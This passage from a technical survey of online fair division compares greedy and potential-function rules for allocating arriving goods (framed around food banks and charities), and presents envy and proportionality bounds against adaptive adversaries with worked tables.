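An exact solution is practical when there are only a few agents and their values are small whole numbers. The algorithm goes through the goods in order and records every reachable combination of each agent's value for every bundle, along with the total envy so far. For a fixed number of agents with identical whole-number values, a faster method gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

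The measure counts only the largest envy in each round, so a plan with a low total may still be unfair, leaving the same charity worst off throughout.

A food bank with several pallets in storage may also be able to choose which one to hand out next. In the example, handing out the large good first would raise the total from 16 to at least 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66. For agents with identical values, Goldberg and colleagues therefore sort the goods from smallest to largest and give each to the agent with the least valuable bundle. The total is then at most 3/2 times the optimum for two agents and n/(n − 1) times the optimum for n ≥ 3. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even for two agents. Graham's rule goes from largest to smallest, which makes the final allocation EFX but can create large early envy that takes many rounds to disappear.

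## Why do simple greedy rules fail, and how much envy is unavoidable?

From here on, allocations are irrevocable, the algorithm has no information about future goods, and the adversary is adaptive. Unless stated otherwise, every good is worth between 0 and 1 to each agent.

No rule can guarantee EF1 under these conditions, so some envy has to build up. In *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018) study how fast it grows. They define envy as vanishing if the maximum envy divided by the number of goods T tends to zero, which allows envy to keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than T. Several natural rules don't meet even this condition.

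### Helping whoever is worst off

One obvious rule gives each good to the most envious agent. Benade and colleagues give an example with two agents where this rule fails. After the first two goods, each new good is worth 1 to the less envious agent and a small amount ε to the more envious one, who receives it. The table uses ε = 0.1, and a negative number means the agent prefers her own bundle by that amount.

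| Round | Value to agents 1 / 2 | Recipient | Envy of agent 1 | Envy of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | agent 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 / 0.25 | agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 / 1 | agent 1 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 / 0.1 | agent 2 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.1 / 1 | agent 1 | 1.3 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 1 / 0.1 | agent 2 | 2.3 | 2.05 |
| 7 | 0.1 / 1 | agent 1 | 2.2 | 3.05 |
| 8 | 1 / 0.1 | agent 2 | 3.2 | 2.95 |

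Each agent's envy rises by 0.9 every two rounds, and after 100 rounds agent 1's envy is 44.6. If every good from round 3 onwards had gone to the agent who values it at 1, neither agent's envy would have exceeded 0.6.

The rule that gives each good to the agent furthest below her proportional share fails on the same table. With two agents, each agent's shortfall is half her envy, so the two rules pick the same recipient. Kahana and colleagues use a very similar sequence to show that, for any k, this rule violates PROPk about as quickly as a fixed rotation.

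A more careful rule gives each good to the agent who will leave the largest envy as small as possible. Benade and colleagues report that envy under this rule also grows in proportion to T. A repeating block of three goods shows why. Suppose ties go to agent 1, and the first good is worth 1 to both agents. Agent 1 gets it, and agent 2 envies her by 1. The next two goods are each worth 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.1 to agent 2. The rule gives both to agent 2, because this lowers the largest envy, first to 0.9 and then to 0.8. But agent 1 now has a good she values at 1, while agent 2 has goods that agent 1 values at 1.8, so agent 1 also has an envy of 0.8. Each further block adds 0.8 to both agents' envy, which reaches 26.4 after 99 rounds. Giving the first good of each block to agent 2 and the other two to agent 1 would have caused no lasting envy.

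The last of these rules allocates each good so that the worst-off agent's utility is as high as possible. In an example by Kahana and colleagues, agent 1 gets a first good worth 1 to both agents, and every later good is worth 1 to agent 1 and ε to agent 2. With ε = 0.01, the rule gives agent 2 the next 100 goods, because only then is her bundle worth 1 to her. By that point, agent 1 envies her by 99. With a smaller ε, agent 2 gets even more goods before her bundle is worth 1 to her.

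All four rules base their choice on the worst-off agent and give too little weight to how much helping her hurts the other agent. In the table, each good lowers the recipient's envy by 0.1 and raises the other agent's by 1, so the sum of the two envies rises by 0.9 every round. Looking one step ahead does not fix this, because a large increase in someone's envy does not count if that envy stays below the maximum.

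### Greedy rules based on proportions

The utility rule compares one agent's values with another's, but greedy rules that avoid such comparisons can also fail. Choo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division*, test three that divide each agent's values by her total for the goods so far. An allocation is α-PROP1 if every agent's bundle, together with at most one good from outside it, is worth at least α times her proportional share. None of the three rules guarantees α-PROP1 for any positive α.

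Giving each good to the agent who holds the smallest fraction of her total value fails in the same way as before. For example, agent 1 gets a first good worth 1 to everyone, and each of the remaining m − 1 goods is worth 1 to agent 1 and 1/m² to agent 2. Agent 2 always holds a smaller fraction of her total value than agent 1 does, so she gets all the remaining goods, and agent 1 finishes with one good out of m.

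Giving each good to the agent for whom it is the largest fraction of her total value for the goods so far has the opposite fault, because it ignores what each agent already holds. Suppose the first good is worth 1 to both agents and goes to agent 1. Every later good is worth 1 to agent 1 and 1/2 to agent 2. In each later round t, the new good is 1/t of agent 1's total but only 1/(t + 1) of agent 2's, so agent 1 gets every good and agent 2 gets nothing.

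The third rule targets PROP1 directly by giving each good to the agent who would be worst off by the PROP1 measure if she missed it. Choo and colleagues' adversary first sends goods that only the better-off agent values. The rule gives them to the other agent, which brings the two agents' PROP1 fractions close together. The adversary then sends a good that each agent values as much as the best one she has missed. The smaller fraction falls no matter who gets this good. Repeating these steps slowly drives the smaller fraction towards zero. After about 500 goods, this rule still achieved 0.385 of PROP1 on its own bad sequence, compared with 0.008 for each of the other two rules on theirs.

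These rules do much better on ordinary data. Choo and colleagues also simulated eight agents and 40 random goods, with 500 trials for each of four ways of generating values. The two rules that favour badly-off agents were at or near full PROP1 in all four. The rule that favours high relative values had averages ranging from 0.42 to 0.98 across the four. A food bank could therefore use a greedy rule for years without trouble, but it would have no guarantee of fairness.

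### A lead that costs envy to keep or to extend

A better rule can make envy vanish relative to the number of goods, as the potential function in the next section does, but no rule can keep total envy bounded. Benade and colleagues prove this with an adversary who sets each good's value based on the lead d, which is how many more goods one agent has received than the other. The next good is worth 1 to the agent who is ahead and v_d to the one behind. When the agents are level, it is worth 1 to both. The values v_0 = 1, v_1, v_2, … fall by smaller and smaller steps as the lead grows.

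The possible leads form a line of states, with the level state in the middle. Each good given to agent 1 moves the state one step left, and each good given to agent 2 moves it one step right. If the algorithm lets agent 1's lead grow to K, agent 2 has missed goods that she values at v_0 + v_1 + … + v_(K−1), and she envies agent 1 by that amount.

Keeping the lead small also creates envy. Each time the lead goes from d − 1 to d and back, agent 2 misses a good worth v_(d−1) and then receives one worth only v_d. Her envy rises by v_(d−1) − v_d, which is largest near the middle of the line. The algorithm must therefore accept either many round trips near the middle, each adding a lot of envy, or a large one-time increase in envy from moving away from the middle.

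Letting agent 2 take the lead for a while does not reduce her envy. While she is ahead, every good is worth 1 to her, so if the agents are level at the start and end of that spell, the goods each received during it are worth the same to her. The state is on one side of the line (or level) for at least half of all rounds, so the adversary can concentrate on the agent who is behind on that side.

Benade and colleagues set v_d = (d + 1)^r − d^r, where r is a number just below 1. With r = 0.9, the values begin 1, 0.87, 0.82, 0.79. Reaching a lead of K adds K^r to the envy, and each round trip at that distance adds about r(1 − r)K^(r−2). They prove that the response causing the least envy is to go straight to some lead K, alternate there for as long as possible and return at the end. The table shows how much envy this causes over 10,000 rounds on one side of the line, for r = 0.9.

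| Largest lead K | Envy from reaching it | Envy from going back and forth | Peak envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 670 | 671 |
| 5 | 4 | 77 | 81 |
| 23 | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| 100 | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 0 | 501 |

Even the best choice leaves an envy of 31. In general, the best K is of order √T, which makes the unavoidable envy of order T^(r/2). This holds for every r below 1, so the exponent can be as close to 1/2 as we like, but the constant factor shrinks as r approaches 1. At r = 1 the argument fails, because every good is then worth 1 to both agents and alternation works. Once the envy has peaked, the adversary sends only worthless goods, so the envy remains in round T.

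For n agents, the adversary adds n − 2 agents who value every good at 0. When one of them receives a good, the adversary's state does not change. If the first two agents together receive at least on the order of T/n goods, the two-agent argument gives envy of order (T/n)^(r/2). Otherwise, nearly all the goods go to the added agents, and one of them receives a number proportional to T/n. One of the first two agents valued at least half of these goods at 1. She has received few goods, so her envy is of order T/n, which is even larger.

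Waiting for a batch of m goods before allocating them does not stop envy from growing either. An adversary can put one valuable good in each batch and fill the rest with worthless ones. The lower bound then becomes (T/(mn))^(r/2), because only the T/m valuable goods affect envy.

The two-agent problem is a version of a game that Spencer studied in 1977. An adversary names a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and a player adds the list to a running total or subtracts it, trying to keep every entry of the total small. Here the list records how the two agents' envies change if agent 1 receives the good, and giving it to agent 2 reverses both signs. Benade and colleagues needed their more elaborate construction because a good always moves the two envies in opposite directions, whereas Spencer's adversary can choose any signs.

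### A shortfall of at least √t/(2en)

Kahana and colleagues close the gap between T^(r/2) and √T with a shorter proof. They prove a lower bound on an agent's shortfall from her proportional share. This shortfall is never more than her largest envy, because the n bundles are worth her share on average, so if her own is worth less, someone else's must be worth at least her share to her. The adversary can force some agent's shortfall above c by round t for any c from 1 to √t/(2en), where e ≈ 2.718. With ten agents and a million goods, it can force a shortfall of about 18.

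To see how, suppose an algorithm is meant to keep every shortfall at or below c. Each agent's score is (n + 1)c minus her shortfall, where a surplus counts as a negative shortfall. Everyone starts with a score of (n + 1)c. As long as the algorithm succeeds, every score is at least nc, so the product of the scores is at least (nc)^n.

The adversary sets each agent's value for a new good in proportion to her current score. Relative to her share, an agent who misses the good loses 1/n of her value for it, and the recipient gains (n − 1)/n of hers. Each agent who misses the good therefore loses the same fraction u of her score, and the recipient's score grows by a fraction (n − 1)u. The product of the scores changes by a factor of (1 − u)^(n−1)(1 + (n − 1)u), which is always less than 1, whoever receives the good. The product keeps falling until some agent's shortfall exceeds c.

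With two agents and c = 1, both scores start at 3, so their product is 9. The first good is worth 2/3 to both agents. The score of the agent who gets it rises to 10/3 and the other's drops to 8/3, so the product falls to 80/9. The next good is worth 0.75 to the agent ahead and 0.6 to the agent behind. In each round, the product falls by its own reciprocal. After 33 rounds it is below 4, so one agent's score is below 2. That agent is more than 1 below her share and envies the other by more than 2.

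Randomising does not help against this adversary, because the product falls by the same factor however the coin tosses land. For a fixed number of agents n, the bound grows as √t. Its dependence on n is weaker than in the bound by Benade and colleagues, which is close to √(T/n).

Both adversaries make new goods more valuable to the agent who is already ahead. Giving such a good to the agent who is behind adds little value for her and deprives the other agent of more value, while giving it to the agent ahead widens the gap.

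### No fixed fraction of PROPk

An absolute bound on envy can be of little use to an agent who values every good at far less than 1. EF1 and PROPk adapt to each agent's values, but Neoh and Teh prove that no online algorithm can guarantee even a small fraction of either against an adaptive adversary. The adversary can make any online algorithm fail α-PROPk, which lets an agent add up to k goods instead of one, for every number of agents, every fixed k and every α above zero. Earlier results had left open whether some algorithm could achieve a fixed fraction of PROP1.

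To show that no positive fraction of PROPk can be guaranteed for n agents, it is enough to show this for PROP1 with two agents. None of the k added goods is worth more to an agent than the best good she did not receive, so an α-PROPk allocation is also (α/k)-PROP1. An algorithm for n agents also works for two if we add n − 2 agents who value every good at zero and give agent 1 any goods they receive. This lowers the guaranteed fraction from α to 2α/n, which is still positive.

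The proof tracks each agent's normalised slack, which is the value of her bundle plus her best missed good, minus α/2 times her total value, all divided by the value of her best missed good. The allocation is α-PROP1 as long as both agents' slacks are at least zero. The adversary also measures new goods in units of each agent's best missed good. If an agent receives a good worth u units, her slack rises by (1 − α/2)u. If she misses it and u is at most 1, her slack falls by αu/2.

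If an agent does not receive a good worth much more than one unit, her slack moves close to 1 − α/2, however large it was before. This happens because the new good becomes both the one she may add under PROP1 and the new unit, which makes any surplus she has built up negligible. The adversary can therefore wipe out an agent's surplus whenever she has one.

For example, when α = 1, the adversary first sends goods that both agents value at 1 until each has received one, and then sends three kinds of goods.

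| Good | Units to agents 1 / 2 | If agent 1 gets it | If agent 2 gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.1 / very many | agent 1's slack rises by 0.05, agent 2's moves to about 0.5; send a squeeze | agent 1's slack falls by 0.05; send a larger reset |
| Squeeze | 0.5 / 1 | agent 1's slack rises by 0.25, agent 2's falls to about 0; send a final good | agent 1's slack falls by 0.25; send a reset |
| Final | 1 / 1 | agent 2's slack falls below zero and PROP1 fails | agent 1's slack falls by 0.5; send a reset |

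Each full cycle lowers agent 1's slack by at least 0.2. If agent 2 gets the squeeze good, agent 1's slack falls by 0.25, then rises by at most 0.05 during the next reset. If agent 1 gets the squeeze good and agent 2 gets the final one, agent 1's slack rises by 0.25 and falls by 0.5, then rises by at most 0.05 during the reset. The algorithm can protect agent 2 only by using up agent 1's slack, which eventually falls below zero.

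Smaller fractions α need more squeeze goods, because missing a good worth one unit lowers agent 2's slack by only α/2. For α = 1/10, Neoh and Teh use 19 squeeze goods in each cycle. Each is worth 77 times as much to agent 1 as the one before, so whenever agent 2 takes one, agent 1 loses more slack than she gained from all the earlier ones.

Knowing in advance how many goods will arrive does not help the algorithm. The adversary's sequence has a finite maximum length over all possible choices of recipients, so the adversary can announce that length at the start and fill any remaining rounds with worthless goods. Random choices do not help either, because the adversary responds to the actual recipients and succeeds whoever they are.

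### Why EF1, EFX and the maximin share fail too

Any α-EF1 allocation is also α-PROP1. Let b be the value an agent places on her own bundle and h the value of the most valuable good she did not receive. In an α-EF1 allocation, she values every other bundle at no more than b/α + h, since removing one good brings it down to b/α or less. All the goods together are then worth at most b + (n − 1)(b/α + h) to her. Multiplying this by α/n gives at most b + h, so the allocation is α-PROP1. Because no fraction of PROP1 is possible, no fraction of EF1 is possible, nor of EFX, which is stricter than EF1.

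For the maximin share, suppose that b + h is less than α times an agent's proportional share. She could fill n bundles one after another, starting with her own goods and moving to the next bundle as soon as the current one is worth more than b/α. Each bundle exceeds b/α by at most h, so it is worth less than her proportional share, and there are enough goods for all n bundles. Her maximin share is therefore more than b/α, so she has received less than α times that share.

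Allowing more items to be removed does not make envy-freeness achievable. An α-EFk allocation is α-PROPk(n − 1), because an agent can add to her own bundle the k goods removed from each of the other n − 1 bundles. For chores, Neoh and Teh prove that no algorithm can keep every agent's cost within a factor below n of her proportional share, even after any fixed number of her chores are removed.

These results do not apply if the algorithm has some information about future goods, or if the adversary must fix the sequence in advance and the algorithm may randomise.

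### Small envy can leave an agent with nothing

An algorithm can keep maximum envy near √T even though it cannot guarantee any fraction of PROPk. Suppose two agents share T = 10,000 goods and the algorithm guarantees envy of at most √T = 100. If agent 2 values every good at 0.01, the algorithm can give her nothing and still meet this bound, because she values all the goods together at only 100. Her proportional share is 50, and adding one good would bring her to only 0.01, or 1/5,000 of that share.

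Neoh and Teh's adversary exploits this difference. The resets use goods worth far more than anything before them, so when all values are divided by the largest one to fit the range from 0 to 1, most goods are worth almost nothing. An agent can then receive almost none of the goods' total value to her and still have little envy in absolute terms. The √T bound is therefore most useful when an agent often values goods at a sizeable part of the maximum. If agent 2 valued each of the 10,000 goods at 1, envy of 100 would be 1% of their total value to her.

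The fraction of PROP1 that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee must shrink as more goods arrive, but it can shrink slowly. Du and Sun (2026), in *Online Fair Division: Pushing the Frontier of Approximate Proportionality*, give a deterministic algorithm that guarantees a fraction of order 1/log(nm) after m goods, without knowing m in advance. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 4n log log m / log m once m is large enough. For two agents, this limit falls below 1 only after hundreds of billions of goods, so it has little relevance to any real food bank.

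## How does a potential function decide where each new good goes?

The greedy rules fail because they account only for the worst-off agent. A lottery that doesn't use the agents' values does much better. Benade and colleagues work out how much envy the lottery causes, then turn the lottery into a deterministic rule with the same guarantee. The adversary is still adaptive, but the deterministic rule requires the horizon T as an input. All logarithms below are natural.

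### Giving each good to a random agent

Uniform random allocation gives each good to each of the n agents with probability 1/n, regardless of how much they value it. Let f_ij be agent i's envy towards j, which is negative when i prefers her own bundle. A good that i values at v raises f_ij by v if j gets it, lowers it by v if i gets it, and leaves it unchanged if anyone else does. Rises and falls are equally likely, so f_ij is a random walk without drift. If T goods arrive and each is worth 1, the walk moves about 2T/n times and typically ends about √(2T/n) from zero. For ten agents and 10,000 goods, this is about 45.

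Benade and colleagues prove that an adaptive adversary gains nothing by choosing values in response to the lottery's results, because its best strategy is to make every good worth 1 to everyone. For any fixed sequence of recipients, the maximum envy is the largest of several linear functions of any single value, so its average is highest when that value is 0 or 1. To rule out 0, they work backwards from the last good. Raising agent i's value for a good from 0 to 1 can lower the maximum envy only if i receives that good. They pair each such outcome with the equally likely one in which the good goes to the agent whom i envies most at the end, and conclude that the average does not fall.

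When all values equal 1, the steps of the walk are independent. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded steps is likely to stray from its average. Here it shows that f_ij reaches a level λ with probability at most exp(−3nλ²/(12T + 2λn)). For λ = 10√(T log T / n), these probabilities add up to at most 1/T over all pairs of agents, provided that T ≥ n log T. Envy never exceeds T, so these unlikely cases add at most 1 to the expected maximum envy, which is therefore of order √(T log T / n).

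Neoh and Teh replace log T with log n in the bound for sequences that the adversary fixes in advance. The worst case for expected envy is a fixed sequence, so the improvement also applies to expected envy against an adaptive adversary. For ten agents and 10,000 goods on a fixed sequence, they show that envy is at most 194 with probability 99%. They also show that the lottery can't do much better. If every good is worth 1 to everyone and there are at least n goods, the expected maximum envy is at least 0.099√(T/n).

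That sequence is one of the easiest for any rule that tracks bundles, since giving each good to the poorest agent would keep envy at 1 or less. But the lottery has one advantage over such rules. It does not use the agents' values, so its guarantee still holds if a charity learns what a crate is worth only after receiving it. Benade and colleagues show that no deterministic rule can make envy vanish in that case. With two agents, for example, the adversary can work out who will get the next good and make it worthless to her and worth 1 to the other agent. After T goods, the two agents' envies add up to at least T.

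### Turning the lottery into a rule

If the allocator sees each good's values before assigning it, randomness has no advantage in principle against an adaptive adversary. Both can see every past move, so the allocator could search all possible continuations and find a deterministic choice at least as good as randomizing. But with n agents and T goods, there are n^T possible sequences of recipients, even before considering the values the adversary might choose.

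Benade and colleagues avoid this search by using pessimistic estimators, a technique that Raghavan published in 1988. If a lottery allocated every good after the current one, the final envy would exceed a chosen target with some probability. That probability is hard to calculate exactly, so the allocator uses a simpler estimate that is never too low, and gives each good to an agent for whom the estimate does not rise. If the estimate starts below 1, it is still below 1 after the last good. The final envy is then fixed, so the probability that it exceeds the target is either 0 or 1, and it must be 0 because it cannot be higher than the estimate.

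The estimate is the potential function. After t goods, it is

φ(t) = the sum of C^(T−t) · exp(s(f_ij(t) − λ)) over all ordered pairs of different agents i and j.

The pairs are ordered because i's envy towards j and j's envy towards i count separately, so there are n(n − 1) terms. The symbols have the following meanings:

- f_ij(t) is agent i's value for j's bundle minus her value for her own after t goods.
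- λ = 10√(T log n / n) is the target for the final envy.
- s = √(2 log(1 + n log n / T)) sets how steeply the penalty rises. One more unit of envy multiplies a pair's term by e^s.
- C = 1 + (e^s + e^(−s) − 2)/n is an allowance for the uncertainty that each later good adds. It appears once for each of the T − t goods still to come.

The estimate is never too low. When a later good that i values at v arrives, the lottery multiplies exp(s·f_ij) by e^(sv) with probability 1/n, by e^(−sv) with probability 1/n, and by 1 otherwise. The average factor, 1 + (e^(sv) + e^(−sv) − 2)/n, increases with v and equals C when v = 1, so it is never more than C. Over all the remaining goods, the average of exp(s·f_ij) therefore grows by a factor of at most C^(T−t). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Envy above λ means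 that exp(s·f_ij) exceeds exp(sλ), so the probability of such envy is at most the pair's term in φ(t). Adding up the terms gives an upper bound on the probability that some pair's envy exceeds λ.

The allocator calculates the new potential for each of the n possible recipients and gives the good to the one with the lowest. This choice never raises the potential. By the same calculation as before, the average of exp(s·f_ij) over the n recipients is at most C times its old value. Each term also loses one factor of C because one fewer good is still to come, so the average of the n new potentials is no higher than the old potential, and the lowest of them is no higher than that average. This step uses only the current bundles and the current good, so it works however the adversary chose that good.

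The remaining step is to check that the potential starts below 1. Before any goods arrive, every f_ij is zero, so the potential is n(n − 1) · C^T · exp(−sλ). For this choice of s, e^s + e^(−s) ≤ 2exp(s²/2) = 2 + 2n log n / T, so C is at most 1 + 2 log n / T and C^T is at most n². If T ≥ n log n, then sλ is at least 11.7 log n, so the potential starts below n² · n² / n^11.7, which is less than 1.

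After the last good, no factors of C remain and every term is below 1, so every f_ij is below λ. The maximum envy is therefore less than 10√(T log n / n). If there are fewer than n log n goods, the allocator can hand them out in rotation. Nobody gets more than log n goods, rounded up, so no one's envy can exceed that number.

### What the rule compares

The factor C^(T−t) · exp(−sλ) is the same for every pair and every possible recipient, so it doesn't affect the choice. The target λ and the allowance C matter only for the proof. The rule gives each good to whichever agent makes the resulting sum of exp(s·f_ij) over all pairs lowest. Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues (2023) describe this rule in *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* as an exponential penalty on each pairwise envy.

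Giving a good to agent k lowers the penalties on k's envy towards everyone else and raises the penalties on everyone else's envy towards k. For example, suppose three agents share 100 goods, so s is about 0.25. Agent 3 envies agent 1 by 6 and values agent 2's bundle as much as her own. Agents 1 and 2 each value their own bundle at 2 more than any other. A good arrives that is worth 1 to agents 1 and 2 and 0.2 to agent 3. The sum of penalties rises by 0.14 if agent 1 gets the good and by 0.07 if agent 3 does, but falls by 0.04 if agent 2 does, so the rule gives it to agent 2. Agent 3 is the only envious agent, but giving her the good would lower her penalties by less than it would raise those of the other two. Agents 1 and 2 value the good equally, but giving it to agent 1 would increase agent 3's envy towards agent 1, which is already the largest envy.

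The parameter s determines how much envy counts compared with the value of the new good. If s were close to zero, an extra unit of envy would add the same penalty for everyone, and each good would go to the agent who values it most. Benadè and colleagues give an example in which every good is worth 1 to agent 1 and 1/2 to agent 2. Agent 1 gets all of them, and agent 2's envy reaches T/2 after T goods. If s were very large, only the largest envy would count, and the rule would greedily minimize the largest envy after each good. Under that rule, envy can also grow in proportion to T. The chosen s lies between these extremes and is roughly proportional to 1/√T.

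The rule does not depend on λ, so its guarantee is better than the round number in the proof. The sum of penalties starts at n(n − 1) and grows by a factor of at most C in each round, so after t goods no agent's envy can exceed (log(n(n − 1)) + t log C)/s. The table compares this bound after the last good with the simpler formula and with a fixed rotation, which keeps envy at or below T/n because no one receives more than T/n goods.

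| Agents | Goods | 10√(T log n / n) | Bound from the sum of penalties | Fixed rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 59 | 12.4 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 48 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 480 | 134 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 4,799 | 1,342 | 100,000 |

With ten agents and 100 goods, the rotation has the better guarantee, because each agent gets only ten goods. With a million goods, the potential rule limits envy to 0.13% of the number of goods, while the rotation allows up to 10%.

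The bound grows steadily with t, so s needs to suit the actual number of goods. If two agents expect 100 goods and 10,000 arrive, the bound is about 830, compared with 125 if they had known the true number. Kahana and colleagues have since found rules that don't require knowing the number of goods in advance.

### A hundred goods for two agents

With two agents and 100 goods, s is about 0.166 and the target is about 59. An agent's penalty doubles with every 4.2 units of envy. The rule is closely approximated by multiplying each agent's value for the new good by her current penalty and giving the good to the agent with the larger product. If a good is worth twice as much to agent 1 as to agent 2, agent 2 gets it only if f_21 exceeds f_12 by at least 4.2. If it is worth ten times as much to agent 1, the difference must be at least 13.9.

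The next table shows how the rule allocates the first six goods of the sequence on which the most-envious-first rule failed. Ties go to agent 1, and negative numbers again mean that an agent prefers her own bundle.

| Round | Value to agents 1 / 2 | Sum of penalties if agent 1 / agent 2 gets it | Recipient | f_12 / f_21 afterwards | f_12 / f_21 under most-envious-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
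| 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.01 / 2.01 | agent 1 | −0.5 / 0.5 | −0.5 / 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 / 0.25 | 1.91 / 2.13 | agent 1 | −1.5 / 0.75 | 0.5 / 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 / 1 | 2.10 / 1.75 | agent 2 | −1.4 / −0.25 | 0.4 / 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 / 0.1 | 1.65 / 1.88 | agent 1 | −2.4 / −0.15 | 1.4 / 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.1 / 1 | 1.81 / 1.51 | agent 2 | −2.3 / −1.15 | 1.3 / 2.15 |
| 6 | 1 / 0.1 | 1.42 / 1.62 | agent 1 | −3.3 / −1.05 | 2.3 / 2.05 |

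The two rules first choose differently in round 2. Agent 2 is the envious one, so most-envious-first gives her the good, even though agent 1 values it four times as much as she does. The potential rule gives it to agent 1, which raises agent 2's envy to 0.75. In round 3 the potential rule gives agent 2 a good that she values at 1, and after that neither agent envies the other. Under most-envious-first, both agents are envious from round 2 onwards.

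The potential rule also limits envy when every good is worth 1 to agent 1 and 1/2 to agent 2. Agent 1 gets the first three goods, after which f_21 is 1.5 and f_12 is −3. The difference of 4.5 is just enough for agent 2 to get the fourth. From then on the agents alternate, and agent 2's envy never rises above 1.5. If every good went to the agent who valued it most, her envy would reach 50.

A fairer test of the potential rule is a sequence designed to defeat it, which neither of the earlier sequences was. Suppose the first good is worth 0.465 to both agents, and each later good is worth 1 to the less envious agent and 0.86 to the more envious one. The rule gives each later good to the more envious agent. Her envy falls by 0.86 and the other agent's rises by 1, so over two rounds each agent's envy rises by 0.14. After 100 goods, the maximum envy is 7.4.

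The adversary can't speed this up by making the goods worth less to their recipients. At a value of 0.85 instead of 0.86, the next good would go to the less envious agent. Most-envious-first has no such threshold, so goods worth only 0.1 to their recipients could raise envy to 44.6 in the same number of rounds.

This also explains why envy under the potential rule grows like √T. In the last example, the adversary gains about s every two rounds, or roughly sT/2 in total. Since s is roughly proportional to 1/√T, the total is of order √T.

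Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* that no rule can guarantee envy of lower order than √T against an adaptive adversary. For two agents, Spencer's work on balancing games had already given a deterministic rule that keeps envy within order √T. The potential function works for any number of agents, but Spencer's rule doesn't carry over directly to more than two.

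### Adding a second penalty

The proof needs only that, in each round, the potential's average over all possible recipients does not rise. If two potentials both meet this condition, so does their sum, and an allocator can pursue two goals at once by choosing the recipient who makes the sum lowest. The best recipient for one goal may not be the best for the other, but some recipient always keeps the sum from rising.

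Neoh and Teh add a second potential because an agent can have little envy and still receive almost nothing. This potential penalises agents who fall behind a certain fraction of PROP1. Neoh and Teh assume that the allocator knows each agent's highest value for any good that will arrive, and they measure her other values as fractions of it. The envy potential starts below 1/2 and the second potential starts at no more than 1/2, so their sum stays below 1.

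The resulting allocation keeps envy, in these units, to at most 11√(T log n / n) when T ≥ n log n. It also guarantees every agent a fraction of PROP1 of order 1/log n, about 0.32 for ten agents. Adding the second goal therefore increases envy very little.

### Goods that arrive in batches

A food bank may be able to wait until the evening and allocate all of the day's goods together. Suppose the goods arrive in T/b batches of b goods each. If each batch is only made EF1 on its own, the same agent may lose out every time, and her envy can reach T/b. The random walk stays near zero only if each step is small and averages zero.

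Benade and colleagues achieve both by first dividing each batch as if the goods could be split. They lay the goods side by side to form a strip. Stromquist proved in 1980 that such a strip can always be cut into n pieces, one for each agent, so that nobody envies anyone else. Each agent's piece has at most two cut ends, so she shares at most two goods with others and receives the rest whole.

Take a batch of four goods for two agents.

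| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

With two agents, an easy way to find the cut is to divide the strip where agent 1 values both sides equally and let agent 2 choose a side. Here the first side is good 1 and three quarters of good 2, which agent 1 values at 1.2, half of her total. Agent 2 prefers the other side, which is worth 1.6 to her, so agent 1 gets the first.

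Good 2 must now go whole to one of them. A lottery that gives it to agent 1 with probability 3/4 would be as fair on average as the split. Her bundle is worth 0.2 more to her than agent 2's if she wins and 0.6 less if she loses, so the average difference is zero. With more agents, an agent might lose both of her shared goods while another agent gets two shared goods whole. Even then, the difference in value she sees between their bundles changes by at most 4 from what it was when the goods were split.

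As before, a potential function replaces the lottery. For each pair, it adds up these shifts over all batches so far. Since nobody envies anyone in the split divisions, actual envy is at most this total. The allowance for each later batch is larger than C because a step can be as large as 4 instead of 1. The rule allocates the shared goods in the way that gives the lowest potential. The potential does not rise on average over the lottery's outcomes, so at least one allocation does not raise it.

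If the four goods are the first batch, good 2 goes to agent 2. Compared with the split, this makes agent 1 worse off by 0.6 when she compares herself with agent 2, but makes agent 2 better off by 1.2 when she compares herself with agent 1. The rule carries agent 1's 0.6 forward, so she has a stronger claim to the next shared good.

This method keeps the maximum envy to at most 100√(T log n / b) when T ≥ b log n. With fewer than log n batches, making each batch EF1 keeps envy within log n.

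For three or more agents, finding the cuts is harder, because Stromquist's theorem only shows that they exist. Benade and colleagues write the search as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it for small batches, but the running time may grow very quickly. They leave open whether a fast method exists. Such a method could give an agent several separate pieces, as long as the division is free of envy and each agent shares only a few goods.

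A food bank can also ignore the batches and allocate the day's goods one at a time, which guarantees 10√(T log n / n). The batch guarantee is better only when b is more than 100 times n, which for ten charities means more than 1,000 crates a day. Much of that threshold comes from loose constants in the proof. Ignoring constants, the batch guarantee is better once b exceeds n.

For single goods, the potential rule comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound from the previous section. The gap is wider for batches, where the lower bound is close to √(T/(bn)). Ignoring logarithms, the better of the two guarantees exceeds this bound by a factor of √b when the batches are smaller than the number of agents, and by √n when they are larger. With ten charities and large batches, the guarantee could therefore be about three times as high as necessary, ignoring constants as well.

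## Can the bound hold after every round without knowing when the goods will stop?

The exponential rule requires knowing how many goods will arrive and the most that any of them can be worth, and a food bank seldom knows either. The theorem by Benade and colleagues also covers only the final allocation, so it guarantees little on a day when donations stop early.

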